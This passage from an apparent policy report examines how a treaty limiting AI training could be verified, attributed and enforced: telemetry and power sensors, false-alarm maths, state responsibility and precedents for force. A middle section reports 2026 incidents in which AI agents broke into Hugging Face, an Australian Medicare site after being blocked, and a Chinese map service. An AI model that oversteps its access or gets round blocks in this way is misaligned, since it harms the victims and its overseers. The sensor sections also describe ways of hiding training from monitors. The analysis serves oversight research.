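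An owner could also leave a forbidden job out of the records. To catch this, inspectors add up the work they have confirmed and compare it with what the chips could have done. A site with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the other 720,000 are enough for about 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit. At a site with 100,000 chips, the unexplained share would have to stay below 1 per cent to rule out a run of that size.

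An AI company is unlikely to hand its weights and code to a foreign inspectorate for these checks. Harack and colleagues therefore propose combining special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can analyse the evidence without exposing it. Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals might share such a facility. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers so that it could trust the results, while the inspected side would control the doors and cables and let out little more than a pass or fail result.

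Harack and colleagues designed their scheme for unfavourable conditions. They assume that training is spread over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may cover even that work. But they are less confident about detecting and responding to an emergency in progress than about verifying ordinary rules. They rate an agreement on emergencies as only "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious effort, and a first-strike clause would depend on something very similar.

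### What sensors could recognise in 2026

Physical sensors could help with the accounting. If a site secretly trains a model, its declared jobs may run more slowly than they should, its chips may use more power than those jobs need, or the pattern of power use may look wrong. Three experiments in 2026 tested how well such signals reveal training.

The simplest signals come from the chips. Nvidia chips can report their power use, temperature, memory use and similar figures every second without slowing down. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) recorded these figures in 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to servers with eight data-centre chips. Its classifier recognised 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work.

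They then spent five rounds disguising training in new ways and teaching the classifier to recognise the disguises. The classifier was right 95.2 per cent of the time on average against outside disguises it hadn't been taught, and at least 99.6 per cent of the time when the run used several chips. Detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the evader could study the classifier's inner workings.

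These measurements come from real hardware, but the classifier judges activity in 30-second windows. Each chip produces 2,880 windows a day, so at the reported error rate an average chip in lawful use would be wrongly flagged about 88 times a day. Inspectors would therefore have to combine many readings before raising an alarm. They would also need tamper-resistant hardware to take the readings, a signed channel to send them and protection for the monitoring software, because an owner who controlled the machine could otherwise falsify the results.

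A meter on the building's power supply avoids that problem. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the rhythm that appears when many chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again. The rhythm drifts as equipment slows down or heats up, so they used a method that physicists use to track drifting signals when searching for gravitational waves. They had no power records from a real data centre, so they tested the method on simulated ones. At two or more readings a second, it detected undisguised training in at least 96 per cent of five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

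They also simulated eight ways of hiding training. The most effective hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but a training run spans many windows. When they combined the windows, they caught 44 per cent of these runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. They set this test so that only about 0.1 per cent of lawful sites would trigger it.

In a real training test on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the strongest method of hiding a run also needed 93 per cent more compute to train a small model to the same level. At that rate, a five-week run would take nearly ten weeks, although nobody knows whether the penalty would be the same for a model thousands of times larger. On 100,000 H100s, a hidden run would take about 13 hours to match an open run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take seven. If the simulation is accurate, the meter would detect more than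 three-quarters of such hidden runs before they finished.

The meter detects a rhythm but can't identify what is producing it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, a chip's own power-control cycle and user requests that arrive in regular bursts. Three versions of the test classified all five as training at least 97 per cent of the time. The draft treaty also permits small training runs, which have the same kind of rhythm, and the method can't distinguish them from forbidden runs because it can't measure a run's size.

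A sensor closer to the chip can pick up more detail. In a November experiment reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply cable of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip's AI work used a model with only 168 million weights. Kimpson trained a detector to recognise the declared work, which was processing prompts, writing answers and sitting idle, and to flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

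The low number of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chip was serving for only about 29 minutes of those 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. There were no false alarms while it was serving, but the test was so short that the true rate could be as high as six an hour. A commercial site would also run many models under changing demand, and inspectors would need a reference recording of each kind of work. One check that used a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

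The recording is also a weak point, because if it contains hidden training, the monitor can miss later training while raising no false alarms on lawful work. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and regularly test the monitor with known training. Even when the monitor works, an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a physics calculation that somebody forgot to list. Kimpson compares this to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation.

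### How often an alarm would be right

Bayes' rule shows how far rare cheating reduces the value of an alarm:

chance that an alarm is right = *p* × *d* ÷ [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

*p* is the share of sites that cheat, *d* is the share of cheats that the test catches, and *f* is the share of honest sites that it flags. The table sets *d* at 6 in 7, about what Kimpson and colleagues achieved in a day-long test against the strongest hiding. The lower value of *f*, 0.1 per cent, comes from the same test. The higher value, 1 per cent, is the rate they used for single five-minute windows and stands here for a less reliable test. The values of *p* are invented, so the results are only illustrative.

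| Sites that cheat | Honest sites flagged | Alarms per 10,000 sites | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 86 true, 99 false | 46% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 86 true, 10 false | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9 true, 100 false | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9 true, 10 false | 46% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few cheats. If 1 per cent of sites cheat and the test flags 1 per cent of honest ones, only about half the flagged sites would be cheating, even if the test caught every cheat.

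The 90 per cent figure is probably too optimistic for a real inspectorate, because it assumes that honest sites resemble the simulated ones. Suppose that 2 per cent of honest sites run a lawful load with a rhythm like that of training, and that the meter flags all of them. False alarms would rise from 10 to about 208, and 29 per cent of alarms would be correct. Inspectors could learn to recognise such loads at each site, but they would need access to the equipment.

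False alarms also accumulate over time. An inspectorate might restart the day-long test every morning to catch a run whenever it began. If each test had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest site would have a 31 per cent chance of at least one in a year, and 300 honest sites would together produce about 110 false alarms a year.

A second test of a different kind would help a great deal. Suppose that inspectors answer every alarm by repeating a sample of the site's work and checking its accounts, and that this also catches 6 cheats in 7 and wrongly fails 1 per cent of honest sites. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the figure of 46 per cent in the first row rises to about 99 per cent for a site that fails both. However, only 73 per cent of cheats would fail both. A second power sensor would be a poor choice for the second test, because a lawful load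 that sets off a false alarm on one sensor would probably do the same on the other.

Even a correct alarm would show only that somebody was training a model, not that the run had passed the treaty's limit. Inspectors already in the building could ask for the site's records and go and look.

### What is ready, and who has to trust it

| Method | Readiness | What the inspectors have to trust | What the inspected side has to trust |
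|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates from the chip | Basic versions exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them | The site's own chips and the companies that made them | That nobody can use the feature to spy or to shut the site down |
| Network taps | Partial versions might fit existing machines; complete ones need redesigned equipment | That nobody has tampered with the tap | That the tap doesn't leak data or interfere with the work |
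| Repeating the work | Needs a jointly secured data centre and better tests for forgery | The computers that repeat the work | That only the agreed result leaves the building |
| Power and current sensors | Simple devices exist, but nobody has published a test at a real data centre | That all the power passes through the sensor | That the readings reveal little else |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start now | The staff | That inspectors keep to the agreed questions |

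Inspectors could begin by talking to staff, using cameras and counting chips. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a large secret run would normally involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for the employer to silence its staff.

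The technical methods will take longer. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the methods they had studied needed years of research. Network limits and a secure processor attached to each chip were among the more promising. They thought network limits would require only minor changes to existing technology. Engineers could probably design and test the secure processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing machines. Installing either across the industry would take longer still. A precise system might need a sensor or tap for each chip, or millions of devices in total. One sensor for each rack would be much cheaper but would leave more computing unexplained.

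Trust in the hardware is especially hard to establish between the United States and China. If Chinese inspectors relied on attestation at a site in Texas, they would have to trust certificates from chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. American inspectors in Inner Mongolia might have to trust certificates from Huawei chips. Inspectors can avoid this by bringing their own sensors, but then the host has to trust that the sensors won't be used for spying. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, public design and perhaps develop it together. The host would take apart a random sample of the devices to check for hidden functions, and inspectors would later open others to check for tampering.

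Inspectors face the same problem when they repeat a job. It is easiest to use the same kind of chip as the owner, but its manufacturer may have hidden something in it. The owner could instead convert the code to run on the inspectors' chips, but both sides would have to agree beforehand how closely the results must match.

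## The AI agent incidents of 2026: tracing an act to a responsible party

After inspectors prove that a data centre did forbidden training, they still have to establish which machines did it, which people or company ran them, and which state is responsible under international law. Confidence falls at each step. Suppose analysts are 95 per cent sure that they have the right machines, 80 per cent sure who ran them if the machines are right, and 50 per cent sure that a government gave the order if both earlier findings are right. Their confidence that the government was behind the run is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38 per cent.

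Nobody has yet had to attribute a prohibited training run, because no treaty prohibits one. In 2026, however, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times, and somebody had to work out whose agents they were. These incidents raised the same questions about machines, operators and states that a prohibited training run would raise.

### How OpenAI discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face

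Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data sets for the public. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement before the attacker was identified, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox, who reports and who answers* (2026).

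The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI did not yet suspect them on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert flagged odd activity inside the company's own systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the attack. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

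The two companies traced the attack a week after it ended by comparing records they had kept separately. A secret training run would be harder to trace because it has no victim with records of its own, and a government hiding one would not compare records with its rivals.

The trail also led through companies that had done nothing to Hugging Face. The agents had used computers at Modal, a cloud provider, whose chief technology officer told Reuters that a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet. He said nobody had broken into Modal's own platform, according to the statement reproduced in Willison (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) recounts that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to say that the maintainers of the hacking test OpenAI was using had played no part, and that an unknown third party had set up the outside system. A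 government that struck back at the first machine it identified could easily have hit one of these bystanders.

OpenAI later commissioned an outside review. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, conducted it and published it as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but not what OpenAI's staff knew and did in the following week, which another government would most want to check if it suspected that an "accident" was deliberate.

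### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching medical spending and broke in after the site blocked it. Nobody in the Australian government noticed. The site held figures about the population as a whole and no patient records.

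OpenAI reported the break-in to the government about 83 days after it happened. The dates usually given, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart, but they come from different time zones. According to documents that the government gave to parliament in November, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after the break-in, following a review of billions of agent runs. The company then took another 29 days to email the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff read it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the break-in nine days after the email was sent.

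*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion. Even if OpenAI had emailed on the day its staff recorded the incident, the warning would have come more than seven weeks late. A five-week training run that began on the day of the break-in would have finished in July.

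Outsiders could have found some of this without OpenAI's help, but not all of it. In September, researchers at the American non-profit Transluce and elsewhere searched the public records of a web security service for traces of AI agents. Their paper, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), reports three attempts to hack public data providers, including a different Australian government website. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to agents that others had already traced to OpenAI. The rest may have had the same source, but the public records didn't prove it.

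### The machines were Tencent's, but whose model was it?

Between 28 September and 8 October, a group of agents tried more than 2,600 times to get information from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. They sought details such as which entrance to a zoo most visitors used. Independent researchers traced the activity to Hong Kong servers belonging to Tencent, another Chinese technology company, but could not establish which AI models controlled the agents, according to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*.

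Some of the agents called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) think the agents were probably mistaken. A model can pick up another model's name from its training data, so what it calls itself is poor evidence of who made it. The researchers found that the agents' computing environment matched that of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI unit. Two days after they published their full report, Tencent said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, and that the activity did not come from Hunyuan's own models (The Indian Express, *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*). Both accounts can be true, since Hunyuan's computers can run other companies' models.

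In this case, the researchers identified the machines from outside, the company confirmed who was running them, and the public still doesn't know whose models they ran. In some cases, the operator is also unknown. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October case involving searches of historical newspapers as "Model and operator unknown".

Contracts can blur responsibility even when all the companies involved are known. Meta blamed its testing partner, Irregular, for an incident involving one of Meta's models. The law firm Sibenco points out that the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and a second OpenAI incident, all arose in Irregular's testing environment, and argues that a company that outsources a task remains responsible for governing it. Because Irregular ran the environment but its clients built the models, a treaty would have to specify in advance which role makes a company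 responsible. Otherwise a developer could avoid responsibility for its riskiest work by moving it to a contractor.

National criminal law doesn't settle this either. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wants governments to enforce existing laws against computer intrusion before they write new ones. But those laws usually require intent or knowledge, and an agent has no legal personality, so a prosecutor has to prove that the company behind it was at fault. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, expects that to be very difficult when an agent does something nobody foresaw, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. Ryan Calo, an American law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, thinks a company would have to be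 at least reckless. He adds that later defendants will find it harder to call such an incident unforeseeable.

A large training run is simpler in this respect, because people have to pay for it, write its code and decide to start it. They can hardly claim it was an accident, though they may say they misjudged its size or what it would produce.

### When a state answers for a company

International law generally holds a state responsible for its own conduct, not for everything its citizens and companies do. The main rules are in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often follow them. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that the law attributes to it breaks one of its international obligations. The conduct can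 be an action or a failure to act, and there is no general requirement of intent.

The conduct of a state's organs, such as its army, ministries and courts, always counts as the state's own. So does the conduct of a company that exercises governmental powers, such as one that runs a prison. Both rules apply even when the official or company exceeds its instructions. If a defence ministry trained a prohibited model, the state could not excuse itself by saying that the laboratory's director had ignored the minister. Just Security warns that if agents running cyber operations for a government escaped control, they could do far more damage than OpenAI's did. Under these rules, that government would probably be responsible for the damage.

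A private company's act counts as the state's if the company acted "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for control in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels and helped to choose their targets. The court held that this did not make the rebels' crimes American acts, because the United States did not have effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them. It still found the United States responsible for its own acts, including arming and training the rebels. In 1999 a UN criminal tribunal required only overall control for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in 2007.

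A state can also become responsible for private acts by adopting them afterwards. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the initial seizure as an act of the Iranian state, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. But it did treat the continuing occupation as an act of the state after Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and ordered it to continue. A government that praised a company's secret training run and moved the resulting model to a military base would risk becoming responsible for the run in the same way.

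Some lawyers doubt that these rules can cope with AI. Jaemin Lee considers it unsettled whether a state can be held responsible for a system that has developed beyond human control. An article in Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the existing rules suffice, because states can be responsible for AI directly or indirectly. The article's view is more convincing for training runs, since the relevant conduct is ordering the run, which people do, regardless of how the finished model behaves.

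It is harder to prove what a government did. In September 2026 the United States claimed that Chinese laboratories had copied American models and that the Chinese government probably knew. Knowledge alone would not make the copying an act of China, because knowing about it is different from ordering or controlling it. Providing money, equipment or a safe place to work would probably not be enough either, according to The Conversation's *Why international law is failing to keep pace with technology*.

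A government's power to regulate a company does not amount to control of what the company does. In mid-2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for every customer. The order doesn't make Anthropic's ordinary conduct American state conduct, but it shows how quickly a government can stop an AI company when it wants to. That ability is more relevant to the state's duty to prevent harm than to attribution.

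### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania watched that coast so closely that nobody could have laid mines there without its knowledge, and it had warned no one. The court based its ruling on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

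Because a victim can't freely investigate on foreign soil, the court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania's control of its territory was not enough by itself to show that it knew about the mines. Britain had also sent minesweepers into the channel to collect proof without Albania's permission. The court ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though the mines were there. A government that raided a foreign data centre to seize its records could expect the same objection.

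Lawyers have proposed using this duty, often called due diligence, when nobody can prove that a state carried out a cyberattack. *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* describes how a victim that cannot identify or reach its attackers could hold a careless host state to account as their proxy. The approach is appealing for an AI treaty because satellites can show which country a building is in, but it makes the host responsible only for its own failure. If a government carelessly overlooked a prohibited run, a demand to shut it down and pay compensation would fit that failure much better than an attack would.

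The duty also covers only acts that violate other states' rights. Breaking into Medicare's website arguably did, but training a model in one's own country currently doesn't. A treaty could make such training a violation among its members, but a country that hadn't joined could reply that it had no duty to stop the run.

### A cluster rented across three countries

Suppose a company from state A rents 20,000 H100s in state B from a cloud provider based in state C, and all three states are members of the treaty. The company signed the contract through a subsidiary registered elsewhere. It begins a five-week training run that will far exceed the treaty's limit. The provider sees the company's payments and electricity use but not its code.

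| State | Connection to the run | When it is responsible under general law | When it would be responsible under a rule modelled on space law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home of the company training the model | If it ordered, directed or controlled the run, or adopted it later | Whenever one of its companies carries out a prohibited run |
| B | Location of the chips | If it knew of the run and failed to take reasonable steps | Whenever a prohibited run takes place on its territory |
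| C | Home of the cloud provider | Rarely, unless it took part or knowingly helped a responsible state | Whenever a prohibited run uses its companies' facilities |

In the first week, state D notices the electricity use and warns B. Until then, B may have known nothing and broken no duty. After the warning, B knows of the suspicion and has to make reasonable efforts to investigate it. B asks the provider who the customer is, and the provider names the subsidiary. When asked, state A says it has never heard of the subsidiary. Tracing the owners through company registers could take weeks.

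B can order the provider to suspend the customer's access before anyone establishes whether A's government was involved, or even who owns the subsidiary. C could give its provider the same order. Suspending access takes minutes and does no permanent damage if the suspicion is wrong, and the investigation can continue while the chips are idle.

If B refuses to act, D can accuse it of breaking the treaty. If D then bombs the building, the people killed will probably be B's citizens, and the destroyed chips will belong to the provider. The company that broke the limit may lose only its rental payments, and it can resume elsewhere if it has saved a recent copy of the model. A run spread over several sites could involve several host states in the same way. MIRI's draft lets a party use force against a "state or other actor", so D would not first have to show that a government was responsible.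 Whether a state may lawfully use force against a private company on another state's territory is a separate and disputed question.

The draft's chip registers would help trace the machines but not necessarily the customer using them. If providers also had to verify who ultimately controlled each large customer and keep that record for inspectors, B could have had the company's name on the first day. Banks already collect similar information about the owners of companies that open accounts.

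### Stolen weights and false trails

*Bumpy road to a meaningful international law of cyber attribution* argues that the most advanced states no longer find it hard to identify the machines behind an intrusion, but still struggle to identify the people or states legally responsible. Deception is one reason. In February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. It contained traces resembling the work of North Korean hackers, but researchers later concluded that somebody had forged them. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

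A state running a secret project could similarly rent chips through a company in a rival country, or leave records that implicate a third country. It would gain most from this under a first-strike clause, since the deception might lead two of its rivals to attack each other. Investigators can guard against this by seeking evidence from sources that the deceiving state could not all have arranged, such as bank records, employees and the electricity company. But these checks take time, which a government under pressure may not allow.

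Stolen weights would mislead investigators even if nobody forged evidence. Suppose a state steals an American company's model, trains it further in secret and uses it for an attack. Analysts who recognise the model will trace it to the company, which may not know about the theft. The resemblance would show where the weights came from but not who did the later training. If the company had kept dated copies, comparing them with the stolen model might show roughly when the two versions separated. A guilty company could falsely claim that somebody had stolen its model, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove if the only logs were the company's own.

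Governments and companies also ask others to trust accusations whose evidence they keep secret. In December 2014 the United States blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures, and Walton describes how experts then disputed whether the United States had blamed the right culprit or had spoken too soon. In November 2025 Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its tools to attack companies and government agencies. It did not explain how it had traced the group to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025). This secrecy is understandable, because publishing such methods would help the next attacker avoid detection. But an accusation that other governments can't check is a poor basis for asking them to accept the use of force.

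### Why nuclear material is easier to trace than a model

Nuclear forensics traces radioactive material to its source. Chemists take the kind of measurements that exposed North Korea's false declaration, look for impurities, and compare the results with samples and records from known reactors and plants. After an explosion, they could do much the same with the debris, though a reliable answer might take days or weeks.

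Nuclear forensics depends on having something to compare the material with. In 1999, Bulgarian border guards at Ruse found a small quantity of highly enriched uranium hidden in a car. American scientists established that it came from reprocessed reactor fuel and estimated when that fuel was reprocessed, but could not determine which country had made it. Even when investigators identify a source, they may not be able to tell whether the government sold the material or a thief took it. The United States has tried to discourage both sale and theft. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush warned that he would hold North Korea fully accountable for passing nuclear weapons or material to others.

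A model's weights and answers may also contain clues to its origin. Two models descended from the same original can have very similar weights, and a model trained on another's answers may answer in similar ways. But developers can keep changing the weights, and outsiders often can't obtain them. An inspectorate could record a short mathematical fingerprint of each large declared model at several points in training. A match between a captured model and one of these fingerprints would connect it to its declared ancestor. A model from a wholly undeclared project would match nothing, and forensics of either kind would usually begin too late to stop the project.

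### Making states answer for every developer

Space law avoids much of the argument about control. In negotiations over the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments and the United States wanted to let companies in. The compromise, Article VI, lets companies operate there but gives states international responsibility for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The appropriate state must also authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. If an American company breaks the treaty in orbit, the United States can't defend itself by proving that it gave no instructions.

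A later agreement, the Liability Convention of 1972, makes a state liable for damage if it launches an object into space, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Several states can therefore be liable for one launch, and the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The victim doesn't have to prove fault for damage on the ground. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union settled for 3 million in 1981.

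An AI treaty with a similar rule would make A, B and C all responsible in the rented-cluster example. Each would then have a reason to license large training runs, inspect them and demand to know who the customers are. The rule would also remove the advantage a government might get from secretly working through a private company, because it would be just as responsible as if it had done the work itself.

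Governments may resist because they would be accepting responsibility for companies they barely supervise today. The United States would take on the most responsibility, since its companies own far more AI chips than any other country's. Rockets are also much easier to attribute than hidden training runs, because radar and infrared satellites can detect a launch within minutes and show where it came from. Someone would have to find a hidden run's machines and their operator before the rule could apply.

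Space law makes states responsible for private activities so that they supervise companies and compensate victims, but it does not treat a company's violation as an attack by its government. If an AI treaty combined automatic responsibility with a first-strike clause, a government could face military action over a training run it had neither ordered nor known about. The treaty would therefore need to limit the rule. It could apply automatic responsibility only to inspections, shutdowns and compensation, and require separate proof of a government's own involvement before anyone treated it as an attacker.

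## Attacks on Osirak, Natanz and Gulf data centres, and what a proportionate response would be

A government that has proved a violation and identified who is responsible still has to decide what it may lawfully do, and whether doing it would help. States have bombed or sabotaged nuclear programmes they considered dangerous several times since 1981, and in March 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centres. These cases give some idea of what force achieves and what its drawbacks are.

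### The law on using force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* lists three exceptions. A state may use force on another's territory if that state consents, if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. A state that relies on self-defence under Article 51 must also immediately report its actions to the Security Council. MIRI's Article XII calls only for a public statement, which can wait until "security permits".

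An armed attack is more serious than many other uses of force. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* gives examples most states would accept, such as bombardment, sending troops or militias across a border, and cyberattacks that kill people or cause significant damage to property. A training run does none of these things, so a government would have to argue that an attack was imminent.

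Article 51 mentions only an attack that "occurs", but many lawyers think a state need not wait until it is attacked. The classic test comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada, which British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A strike on a five-week training run would be hard to justify under this test, because there is time to deliberate. Some lawyers prefer to ask whether the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself, and Terranova expects the idea of imminence to change with technology. The last-chance test would suit a first-strike clause better, but it still applies only if somebody has decided to attack.

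The Lieber Institute's article concludes that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. That conclusion assumes ordinary technological competition. A convincing forecast of superintelligence would make the danger look much greater, but it wouldn't show that China intended to attack.

Self-defence must also be necessary, so a state can't use force if something milder would stop the attack. And it must be proportionate, so the state can use only as much force as it needs to stop the attack.

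A state that claims self-defence has to prove that an attack took place. In 1987 and 1988 the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for either the missile or the mine. It found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A government that bombed a data centre on the evidence of power readings and one informant could expect a similar ruling.

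If a private company carries out the run, a government might rely on the disputed "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state may use force against a private group in another country without that country's consent if the group has carried out an armed attack and the host won't or can't stop the group. Turkey used this reasoning to justify operations in Iraq in 1996, and the United States used it to justify the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. In 1980, South Africa told the Security Council that its operations against guerrillas based in Zambia were "protective action", nearly the same phrase MIRI uses in Article XII.

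Mexico and Brazil are among the states that have criticised the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Terranova would keep "unwilling" but drop "unable", because the poorest countries are least able to stop a group that uses advanced AI and would suffer most of the attacks. Even the widest version of the doctrine requires an armed attack by the private group, and a company that trains a model for sale hasn't carried one out.

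### Whether a treaty can make training an armed attack

MIRI's draft does not call a training run an armed attack. A first-strike clause could go further and define a prohibited run as one, but that would raise three problems.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't accepted it. A country outside the agreement would keep its full protection under the UN Charter, whatever the members agreed to call its data centres. The draft still permits Protective Actions against non-parties.

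Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty, including an AI treaty. Many lawyers also regard the ban on aggression as one of the few rules that no treaty can set aside. The members of an AI treaty can promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes, but that promise wouldn't stop the Security Council from condemning the action.

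The best legal argument for such a clause is that members would have consented to it in advance. There are awkward precedents for this. In 1960 Cyprus accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey each "take action" to restore the country's constitutional order. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, and Turkish troops are still in the north of the island. Lawyers still disagree about whether "action" included force. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes, but only if its assembly decides to, whereas MIRI's draft leaves the decision to one state.

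It is also uncertain whether a state can withdraw consent it has given in advance. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Congo could, at any time and without formalities, withdraw its permission for Ugandan troops to be on its territory. A government accused of a prohibited run might withdraw its consent as soon as it learned that another member was preparing to attack. To prevent this, the draft would keep former members subject to Protective Actions, but a court might not uphold that.

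The Security Council offers a firmer legal basis for using force. It can authorise force against any threat to the peace, even without an armed attack, and its decisions bind countries that never joined the AI treaty. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a decision, so in practice the council could act only against a country that none of them wanted to protect.

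### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha that had not yet started up. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq would have used the reactor to make plutonium for bombs.

The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid twelve days later but imposed no sanctions. In Resolution 487, the council called the raid a clear violation of the UN Charter, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its nuclear sites to the IAEA.

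Drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a dedicated programme, and that the raid prompted it to start one in secret. The raid also forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was slower and harder. By a commonly cited estimate, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000 in the decade after the raid. The IAEA's inspectors found none of this on their regular visits. For years many people considered the raid a success, because Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

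Nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have progressed if the reactor had survived. The raid probably delayed Iraq, but it left other governments knowing less about what Iraq was doing. A government that lost a declared data centre to an airstrike would have a similar reason to continue at smaller sites that it kept off the register.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists and researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted this.

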